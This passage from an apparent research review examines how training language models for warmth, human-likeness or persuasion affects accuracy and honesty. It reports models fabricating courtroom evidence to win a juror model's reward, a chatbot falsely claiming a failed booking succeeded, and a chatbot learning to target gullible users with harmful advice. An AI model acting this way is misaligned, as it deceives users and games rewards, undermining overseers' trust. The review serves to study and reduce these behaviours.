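They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely, with tasks in mathematics, logic, medicine, safety and emotional support. This task-matched dataset had warm and adaptive versions but no neutral one.

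Each cell below gives the change from the original model, in percentage points, for Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek in that order.

| Test | Chat data, tone unchanged | Chat data, warm | Task-matched data, warm | Task-matched data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9, −9, −3 | −9, −6, −2 | 0, −2, 0 | −3, −4, 0 |
| TriviaQA | −2, −5, −14 | −6, −9, −5 | 0, −3, 0 | +1, +3, −4 |
| MedQA | −2, −3, −10 | −3, −4, −9 | 0, +2, −2 | −4, −2, −4 |
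| MASK honesty | −16, +32, −26 | −8, +34, −11 | −23, −9, −13 | −8, +20, −6 |

Across the three accuracy tests, training on the unchanged chat replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Warmth did not add to the loss overall, but it did on TriviaQA for two of the models. With the task-matched data, warm training lowered scores by only 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests, caused the loss. Training on long chats gives a model habits that do not suit short factual questions.

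The task-matched result has other possible explanations. Part of that dataset came from the training questions of the tests themselves, including MedQA, so practice may have offset a loss in accuracy. This cannot explain the results on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which contributed no training questions. But the dataset was also less than a third of the size, and less training leaves a model closer to where it started. Without a neutral version, the experiment cannot show whether warmth itself slightly reduced accuracy.

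### Why the cold models did not get worse

The warm and cold models in Ibrahim's experiment learned from the same conversations, so a mismatch between those conversations and the test questions (distribution shift) should have made both less accurate. Only the warm models became consistently less accurate. Distribution shift alone therefore cannot explain the results for Qwen 32B, Llama 70B or GPT-4o.

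Ibrahim's training may have been too light to do much general damage, which would reconcile the two papers. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and all their models were small. Their training on unchanged replies lowered scores on school mathematics by 14 points for Llama and 27 for DeepSeek, whereas Ibrahim's warm models lost almost nothing on that subject. Shi's training did broad damage, while the damage in Ibrahim's study was concentrated on questions where a model might give a pleasing answer or repeat a falsehood. Ibrahim's result for Llama 8B is the most open to Shi's criticism, because that model had no cold control and did lose general knowledge.

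A second possibility is that the cold style itself improves accuracy. Direct and concise replies suit factual questions, and cold tuning reduced errors by as much as 13 points in some conditions. A benefit of that size could hide a general loss of accuracy from fine-tuning. The gap between warm and cold models would then overstate how much warmth harms accuracy compared with a neutral style.

Shi's neutral control has its own weakness because it uses ChatGPT's original replies, from a 2023 collection, while the warm and adaptive versions were rewritten. If the rewriting also improved the replies in ways unrelated to tone, the warm models had an advantage that could have hidden a harmful effect of warmth. The comparison would have been fairer if the same model had also rewritten the replies in a neutral tone.

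The tests also differed in format. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and required an exact match with the reference answer for TriviaQA. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models write freely. A model that has to pick option A or B has little room to soften a correction or reassure anyone, so multiple-choice tests may miss the behaviour that Ibrahim's team was looking for. An exact-match test can instead overstate errors by marking a correct but chatty answer as wrong.

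Some of the best evidence against Shi's main conclusion comes from their own prompt tests. When they gave Llama 8B Ibrahim's warmth instructions, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58% and its MedQA score from 55% to 43%. The model had no further training, so forgetting can't explain these drops. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA.

A different prompt told the models to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate. With it, both models scored higher on TruthfulQA than with a plain prompt that ruled out emotional language. Their replies to people seeking counselling were also rated slightly more empathetic, though for Llama this gain was only about a quarter of that from Ibrahim's prompt. The result shows that some added warmth is compatible with accuracy, at least in these models, but it does not show whether a very warm model can be as accurate.

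### Honesty fell where accuracy did not

Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." The MASK results fit this claim poorly. On the task-matched data, where accuracy hardly changed, warm training lowered every model's honesty score: Llama from 50% to 27%, Qwen3 from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek from 68% to 55%. The test had only 125 items, so chance could produce a difference of about 12 points between two scores. Llama's fall is clearly larger than that, DeepSeek's is borderline and Qwen3's is smaller.

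The most likely explanation is that MASK prompts put pressure on a model and the accuracy tests do not. The instructions behind the warm training data told the model to treat users "as if you were their closest and most supportive friend". Learning to do this should not change a model's answers to trivia questions, but it may make the model comply with requests for false statements, even though its factual knowledge has not declined. Ibrahim's results support this explanation, since warmth did more harm when users stated false beliefs.

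Adaptive training, which used the same user prompts as uniformly warm training, gives this account some support. Honesty was 15 points higher after adaptive training than after uniformly warm training for Llama, 29 for Qwen3 and 7 for DeepSeek. But the adaptive examples also included firm corrections and professional handling of dangerous requests, which may have helped more than the reduction in warmth did.

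There is also evidence against the idea that warmth makes models less honest. Qwen3's honesty score doubled after training on the chat data, with or without warmth, so the score can change a lot for reasons unrelated to tone. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm raised its MASK score from 12% to 44%. Shi's separate sycophancy test, in which a model picks an answer after reading about a user's opinions, showed no harm from task-matched warm training. But the original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, which left little room for the score to get worse.

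Shi and colleagues also placed emotional sentences before or after the test questions, which raised the MASK score of every model they tried, including those trained to be warm. This seems to contradict Ibrahim's finding about sad users, possibly because Shi's emotional test did not add a false belief about the question. Ibrahim's largest gap came from an emotion together with such a belief.

In a small follow-up, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a reward mainly for empathy, as judged by another model. Empathy improved, while TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. This was a single run with one model, but the prompts came from a different collection of emotional messages, which suggests that the honesty loss is not specific to old ChatGPT conversations.

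### An experiment that would settle it

Research still lacks a single experiment that compares models trained on matched neutral, warm and cold versions of the same data. One model would rewrite every reply in all three styles, at equal length, and human readers would check that each version kept the facts. Researchers would then fine-tune small and large models on each version with identical settings, and repeat every run several times because the MASK scores vary so much. They would test the models in free text and on multiple-choice questions, with and without false beliefs from the user.

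If distribution shift is the cause, the warm and neutral models should lose the same amount of accuracy. If warmth is the cause, the warm models should lose more, especially in free text and when a user is wrong. If the neutral models match the warm ones and only the cold ones do better, the cold models' advantage comes from brevity and directness.

A fourth version of the data, with replies that readers rate as equally warm but that openly correct the user, as a good therapist might, would help separate warmth from agreement. Ibrahim's training replies included validating language, so the definition of warmth used there already comes close to sycophancy. If models trained on the fourth version stay accurate and just as warm, developers can avoid the trade-off by choosing better examples.

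Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper's title. Training a model to be warm with everyone, on any subject, can make it less accurate when users are wrong or upset, and can probably make it more likely to say false things under pressure. It is uncertain how much of the loss on plain factual questions comes from warmth, particularly in small models.

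### Training for human-like replies

Warmth and human-likeness overlap, but a model can also learn to sound human by claiming to live a human life. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo using direct preference optimisation on 10,884 pairs of answers. Llama 3 70B wrote a conversational and a formal answer for each pair, and the training always favoured the conversational one.

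Volunteers then compared answers from the tuned and original models and chose the more human-like one. In about 2,000 votes, they picked the tuned version roughly 90% of the time for Llama and Qwen and 80% for Mistral. Most voters were high-school students whose first language was not English. They judged only human-likeness, so the result does not mean they would rather use the tuned models.

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, all three models scored slightly higher than before. The clearest loss was on a test of following precise instructions, where scores fell by about 9 points for Llama and Mistral and by 3 for Qwen.

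Çalık and Akkus did not test truthfulness. Their benchmarks are a poor substitute, because most of Ibrahim's warm models also kept their general knowledge scores but made more errors on misconceptions and medical questions. The training data are a more direct reason for concern. In the preferred answer of one sample pair, the speaker passes on advice their grandmother gave during a difficult time. In the rejected answer, the speaker admits to being a language model without personal experiences. As in the tests with human judges, a model does better by inventing a human life, but here it learns to do so in ordinary conversation. Çalık and Akkus treat such admissions as a shortcoming that disrupts conversation, although they also recommend that systems disclose that they are machines.

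Users may not want models to sound more human. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduced HumT, a score for human-like tone. It uses a language model to compare how probable a text is as something "he" or "she" said with how probable it is as something "it" said, so the score reflects whether the wording is typical of an individual person or an impersonal source. In existing data on which answers people prefer, users favoured the less human-like answer in many contexts.

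In Cheng and colleagues' data, a human-like tone went together with warmth and social closeness. In the Finnish chat experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT wrote less warmly to pass for a person. The standards were different: HumT compares a personal voice with an impersonal one, while the Finnish judges compared a chatbot with a stranger typing casually. Cheng and colleagues also created DumT, which uses the HumT score to tune a model towards a less human-like tone, and they report that the tuned model performed as well as before. A developer can therefore make a model sound less human, the opposite of what Çalık and Akkus did, without an obvious loss of ability.

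Making a model's writing more human-like can also conflict with preserving the intended meaning. In "Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language" (2025), Pagan and colleagues had nine open models imitate real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They tried several ways of making the imitations more realistic, including fine-tuning and instructions about style. They used a trained classifier instead of human judges to distinguish the imitations from the real replies, and also measured how closely each imitation matched the meaning of the user's actual reply.

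The classifier could still tell the models' replies from human ones after these adjustments, with emotional tone among the clearest signs. Instruction-tuned models produced less human-like text than the same models before tuning. Methods that made the text harder to detect often moved its meaning further from the real person's reply. This trade-off concerns faithfulness to one person's message rather than factual accuracy, since the original reply may itself be false. It matters most to researchers who use language models to simulate people, because a realistic imitation may misrepresent what those people think.

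### Agreeable characters

Developers and users can also change a model's manner by giving it a character to play. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 short character descriptions, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested them on 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each model first answered a 40-item personality questionnaire as each character, which gave a score for agreeableness. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement. A program used keywords and patterns to sort the replies into agreement, partial agreement and disagreement.

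Nine of the 13 models agreed with the user more often when playing more agreeable characters. The correlation in these models ranged from 0.22 to 0.87 and was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the other four, the smallest agreed with everything regardless of its character, and the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, agreed less often when its character was more agreeable (a correlation of −0.48). The largest effect between the more and less agreeable characters is 2.33 standard deviations in the abstract but 1.28 in the results table.

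On average, however, the same nine models agreed with the user less often when playing a character than when answering as the ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as an assistant and 5% in character. Shah and colleagues suggest that a defined personality gives the model a stable basis for its answers. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, because a keyword-based program could miss agreement that a character expresses in its own words.

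The study adds less to the dispute over warmth than its title suggests. It used opinions with no correct answer, so it measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a model can disagree with an opinion without being any more truthful. The study does show that how sycophantic a character looks depends on what it is compared with. An agreeable character looks sycophantic next to a hostile one but may still agree less than the assistant that developers release by default.

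### How people respond to a friendly chatbot

Even if a friendly tone left a model's accuracy unchanged, it could mislead people by making them less likely to question what they read. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested this in a preregistered experiment with 477 people. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

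One of the experiment's two factors was the chatbot's style, which was either more or less conversational. People found the same kind of misinformation more credible when it came from the more conversational version. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that the conversational style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotion.

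The other half concerned ways of checking the answer. Participants saw either no warning or button, an icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to press to check the answer before continuing, or a button they could choose to press. The icon did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is.

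Because every answer in this experiment was false, the result cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or simply makes them trust everything more. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. The warm chatbot gave the neutral chatbot's answers, rewritten with emojis, emotional wording and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants could search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

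When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjustment for factors such as their trust in chatbots (p = 0.030). When it was right, the odds were 1.9 times as high, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The two effects are almost the same size, which fits a general increase in agreement with the chatbot better than an increase specific to false answers, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first result.

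The warm chatbot did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, even when its answer was wrong (p = 0.347). Each question had four options, so some of the people the warm version persuaded might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The difference in warmth was also modest. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7, both above the midpoint of the scale.

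Tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked least.

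## Experiments that train models to persuade simulated audiences

Unlike the training in the warmth experiments, persuasion training rewards a model for how its audience reacts. Reinforcement learning needs a reaction to every trial message, so researchers usually have a second language model play the audience. They can also give the persuader a fixed list of facts, which makes invented facts easy to spot.

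### Prosecutors and a juror model

In October 2026, Wei and colleagues published the most detailed experiment of this kind. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases comes with a fixed list of evidence. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and writes three speeches of about 500 words. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and outputs a probability of guilt after each speech. The researchers trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100.

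One version of the juror is neutral and starts at a 50% probability of guilt. The other is stubborn, starts at 10%, and is instructed to demand "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". In both cases, the prosecutor's reward is the change in the juror's belief plus the small formatting bonus.

Over 100 training steps, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The largest possible shift is 0.90, so the juror typically ended nearly certain of guilt.

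Training increased fabrications as well as the jurors' belief. The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, yet models invented about one fact per game before training and more than six after. Nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games against the neutral one. Wei and colleagues did not report what share of all claims was fabricated, but longer speeches are unlikely to explain the increase because the prompt set the length.

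One case shows how a sceptical audience can lead a model to invent evidence. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and complained that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its second speech, the trained 4B model invented a note in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a public house, which could not have existed because the trial was held no later than 1913.

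The juror could not detect this because it never saw the evidence list, and its prompt stated that whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. In terms of the battery example, the chance of detection q was zero. The experiment therefore shows what a persuader learns when lying carries no penalty, which is the worst case for accuracy.

The researchers had a model check every game for 42 persuasion tactics, 11 of which they class as misaligned. Some of the 11, such as fabrication and misrepresenting real evidence, distort facts. Others, such as telling the juror what probability to hold, are coercive. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%. This increase is much smaller than the increase in fabrications because each tactic counts only once per game, however often the prosecutor repeats it. The 31 tactics classed as aligned include time pressure and appeals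 to fear or guilt, so an "aligned" prosecutor in this study may not be one people would consider fair.

Outside the courtroom, the trained models also fabricated substantially more when they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient.

To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games played by the two models under different prompts, adjusting for the prompt, the model and the strength of the case. The tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief included misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication, but also some acceptable ones, such as appeals to logic. Lies may have been easier to find than good arguments when the case file contained little information.

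### Lies and unnoticed inventions

A model playing the prosecutor may invent a note deliberately or because it has lost track of what the file contains. The test described earlier counts a fabrication as deception if the model rejects it when asked and as hallucination if the model accepts it. The researchers took 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, step 50 and step 100) and put them to the model at each stage. They asked once directly, outside the trial, and once in role, with a judge interrupting the trial to require a truthful answer.

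The models fabricated claims both by lying and out of confusion. Fabrications from later in training were cruder and easier for any given version of the model to recognise, but later versions were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. These trends partly offset each other, so neither lying nor confusion alone explains the rise in fabrication.

Models also accepted more fabrications in the in-role version. Wei and colleagues interpret this as hallucination increasing under pressure. But the model may still have been acting as a prosecutor and defending a claim that helped its case, in which case some of the answers counted as hallucination were further lies. The direct version is less open to this objection, so it gives a better estimate of how well the model can recognise fabrications.

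### Remedies in the courtroom experiment

The simplest remedy was to list the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model, before reinforcement learning, on 614 clean games that contained no misaligned tactics. These came either from the model itself or from a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini. The third approach was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

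reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics used

| Remedy | Measured | Change in misaligned tactics, 4B | Change in misaligned tactics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
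| Rules and penalty | after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Without the penalty, the first three remedies did not last. Once training rewarded only the juror's belief, the models soon returned to misaligned tactics, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In one game the 4B model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims or misrepresentations, then cited an invented letter. It dated the letter 1 November 1849, "just one week before the assault", but the assault took place two days later, on 3 November.

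The penalty's effect lasted because it changed which behavior earned the higher reward. Suppose inventing a witness would raise the final probability of guilt from 0.60 to 0.85. The prosecutor would gain 0.25 and lose 0.30, so honesty would be the better policy. If the invention would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.85, the gain of 0.45 would exceed the penalty, and lying would still be the better policy. The formula also penalizes each kind of tactic only once per game, so five more fabrications after the first add no further penalty. This may be one reason why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion.

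Persuasion improved less under the penalty. The shift in belief grew by 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model, compared with about 76% and 132% under the original reward. When training with the penalty started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the shift grew by 31.0% and 48.5%. The best combination gave small models a balance of persuasion and misalignment similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same test.

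With the penalty, misaligned tactics fell by more than half while persuasion still increased, so much of the loss of accuracy came from how training rewarded persuasiveness rather than from persuasiveness itself. The smaller gains suggest that the forbidden tactics also contributed to persuasion, at least with a juror who believed everything. In the case of the sailor's clothes, a model trained with the penalty cited only real evidence in its first two speeches, and the juror reached 82% and voted to convict. Those speeches left out the testimony of one defendant's wife, who had carried the bag to her own bedroom. The penalty did not discourage this because omission is not among the 11 tactics.

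The last remedy was to train the prosecutor, during reinforcement learning, to also label claims as true or false. The claims included real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and fabrications from earlier games. The researchers made the changed copies about as long as the real items to stop the model from relying on length or style. The model learned to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but the number of misaligned tactics hardly changed. By the researchers' definition, a model that can identify a fabrication and still makes it is deceiving, so this training may have turned some hallucinations into lies. The penalty, by contrast, changed what the model said but did little to improve its ability to detect fabrications.

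### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a gentler pressure, in which two messages compete and the audience picks one. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters. In the first method, the rejection sampling described earlier, the model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one most of the audience preferred. In the second, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

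GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged false claims. In the table, the gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points. The percentages are the share of messages that contained a false claim.

| Task and model | Gain, choices only | False claims | Gain, choices and comments | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.1 pp | 0.9% → 1.4% | +0.5 pp | 0.9% → 1.3% |
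| Sales, Llama | +6.3 pp | 2.3% → 2.4% | +5.9 pp | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4 pp | 5.7% → 7.0% | +3.0 pp | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2 pp | 5.1% → 6.4% | +4.9 pp | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.4 pp | 1.7% → 4.0% | +7.5 pp | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8 pp | 7.8% → 6.6% | +2.4 pp | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract makes the link between persuasiveness and deception look closer than this. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure is for Llama trained on choices alone and the second is for Llama trained on choices and comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and method.

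Relative increases also sound large when the starting rate is low. Each test used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, so Qwen's 57% rise in misleading sales pitches means about five more misleading pitches. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss.

False claims cannot account for most of the models' gains. Llama's pitches won 5.9 points more often after training, while the share with a false claim rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had won, false claims would explain only 0.3 points of the improvement. For Qwen's posts, the same reasoning attributes at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained to false claims. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. In these experiments, lost accuracy was mostly a side effect of training and seldom necessary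 for success, whereas nearly every winning speech in Wei's courtroom experiment contained a fabrication.

The rules of the two games probably explain much of this difference. Wei's juror demanded decisive proof, which the file often lacked, while livelier writing may be enough for a shopper choosing between two descriptions of a watch case. The training also differed. El and Zou fine-tuned on preferred messages for a single pass, whereas Wei and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 100 steps.

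El and Zou repeated the experiment but described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Training again made the models more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches also increased again, by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. Disinformation on social media rose clearly only for Qwen trained with comments. The effect on accuracy therefore depended on how the researchers described the audience, even though the same model played it.

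### Rewarding users' approval

A chatbot can also win users' approval by changing what they believe. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another model, usually a second copy of Llama, acted as the users.

In one task, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a poor rating when the chatbot mentions it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. As in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, the model had access to the correct information, so its false claims were failures of honesty as well as accuracy.

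In a therapy task, the researchers made most of the simulated users independent-minded and a few gullible. The gullible users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful wishes, such as returning to drug use. Even when they were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also mostly failed to detect it, and with 2% gullible users the trained model scored no worse than the original.

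The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task but improved scores on the standard tests. Before training, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot began to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. That question contains no false claim, so a test that only counts falsehoods would show an improvement.

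Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group. It does not measure how large such a group is among real users, because the researchers chose the 2% themselves. They also describe one task as unrealistic. In that task, users who take the chatbot's harmful advice enjoy the result and then rate the chatbot more highly.

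### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Steering and selective emphasis are easier to detect from the listener's beliefs than from the speaker's sentences. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment. For example, a house has five features, such as a garage or a quiet street, each present or absent. A model estimates the buyer's belief about each feature before and after the conversation.

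belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller's hints raise that to 90%, the buyer's distance from the truth grows by 0.4, whether or not any sentence was false. Chatbot C in the battery example would pass MASK but could score badly on this measure. If the seller never mentions the garage and the buyer stays at 50%, the measure shows no change, although the seller has withheld a relevant fact.

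Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. They also correlated at 0.74 with how much the buyer's beliefs changed, whether toward the truth or away from it, and 60 conversations are too few to distinguish 0.74 from 0.79.

Abdulhai and colleagues then tested eight models in four tasks: the house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over items. A model judge labelled about 26% of messages deceptive even without any instruction to deceive. The effect of instruction tuning on deception by Llama 3.1 models depended on the task. In the house sale, tuning raised the belief misalignment score (rescaled from 0 to 1) from 0.20 to 0.67 for the 70B model and from 0.37 to 0.49 for the 8B model. In nutrition advice and the charity appeal, it lowered the score for both models.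 Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models also often became more deceptive when bargaining, but their table shows a fall for the 8B model and no change for the 70B model.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reduce belief misalignment in the house sale. The trained Llama 8B scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which is the 77.6% reduction reported in the abstract. Its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The honesty training may not be the cause, since a model trained only for task success with a different algorithm also scored 0.40. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 and kept task success at 0.52. In this task, fine-tuning therefore removed about half of the misleading effect with little or no loss of persuasiveness, though scores varied widely between conversations.

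### The choice of audience model

All of these rewards depend on the model that plays the audience, and models differ widely in how easily they can be persuaded. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) found that the same persuader had very different effects on three targets.

| Persuader | Effect on Gemma 4 31B | Effect on GPT-5.4 Mini | Effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
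| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 would look like a weak persuader against Gemma and a strong one against GPT-5.4 Mini. None of the three would receive a useful reward against Sonnet.

Small models can be persuaded almost immediately. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) reports that 82.5% of the belief changes in Llama 3.2 3B came at the first persuasive message. Larger models also differ in how well they resist persuasion. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade one another and found GPT-4o over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3 70B. In 2026, Bozdag and colleagues studied models that learn to persuade. The title of that paper, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, states its main conclusion. An audience that gives up correct beliefs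 this easily will reward false arguments that a better-informed audience would reject.

A model trained to persuade may also learn the quirks of one audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) checked for this by training Llama 3.2 3B against Llama 3.1 8B and then testing it on Mistral and Qwen models. It was still more persuasive than before training. It had also learned to include more information, so reinforcement learning for persuasion does not always teach a model to be vague. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they replaced their original juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But language models learn from much the same text, and neither test would detect a weakness they share.

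El and Zou provide the best evidence that these results extend to people. They showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained on choices and comments. Participants preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated shoppers' rate of 55.9%. This supports using model audiences to predict which of two sales pitches people will prefer, but too few of the pitches contained false claims to show whether people believe them.

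Unlike Wei's simulated juror, people can look up a claim, remember being misled, or notice that a trial before 1913 could not have had surveillance video. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might reduce fabrication for this reason, although real people in the place of Williams's simulated travellers could not have seen the failed booking either. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion-trained models on people and also found a loss of accuracy, so the loss is not purely a product of simulation.

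### How well model judges count falsehoods

Every count of fabrications in these experiments comes from another language model acting as a judge. This is easier than general fact-checking because the judge only has to compare a message with a short source, but it still needs careful instructions. Wei and colleagues found that a judge could not reliably spot fabrications when simply asked to. They had it first match the prosecutor's statements to the numbered evidence, then list only specific new facts, such as a named person, a document or a date. They also told it to leave out anything doubtful, so their counts are probably low.

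These experiments measure fabrication more directly than falsehood, because a claim missing from the source may still be true. In one of El and Zou's examples, a pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. In another, a post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as "at least 78". Either claim could have been true, but the model had no basis for it.

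To check their judge, Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review its verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 out of 1. However, they saw the judge's answers first, which tends to raise agreement. The games came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, not from the models that fabricated most. Modest errors by the judge could not explain a jump from one fabrication to more than six, but the exact figure is uncertain.

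The results for the penalty call for more caution because the model that judged the tactics in testing also gave the verdicts that set the penalty in training. A prosecutor could have lowered its count of flagged tactics partly by learning what that judge misses, which is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Repeating the test with a different judge, or with people who had not seen the first judge's verdicts, could show how much of the improvement is real.

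Detecting false claims was harder for El and Zou's judge because they were so rare. In each of the three tests for false claims, the judge agreed with human readers on 18 of 20 messages, but half of the 20 were positive examples. In the real data, it flagged only about 1% of Qwen's sales pitches. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of honest pitches, nearly all of those flags could be false alarms. A constant error would largely cancel out when comparing pitches from before and after training, but the error could grow if the judge tended to flag enthusiastic writing as deceptive, since training made the pitches more enthusiastic.

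## Persuasion trials with human participants

Only trials with people can show whether a model actually persuades them. The largest trials also checked the accuracy of the models' claims, and in several of them accuracy fell as persuasion rose. It is harder to tell whether the false claims helped persuade people or merely appeared alongside something else that did.

### The largest trial

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. In total, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Each model argued for a set position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Conversations had to last at least two exchanges and could run to ten. The average was seven exchanges over nine minutes.

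GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

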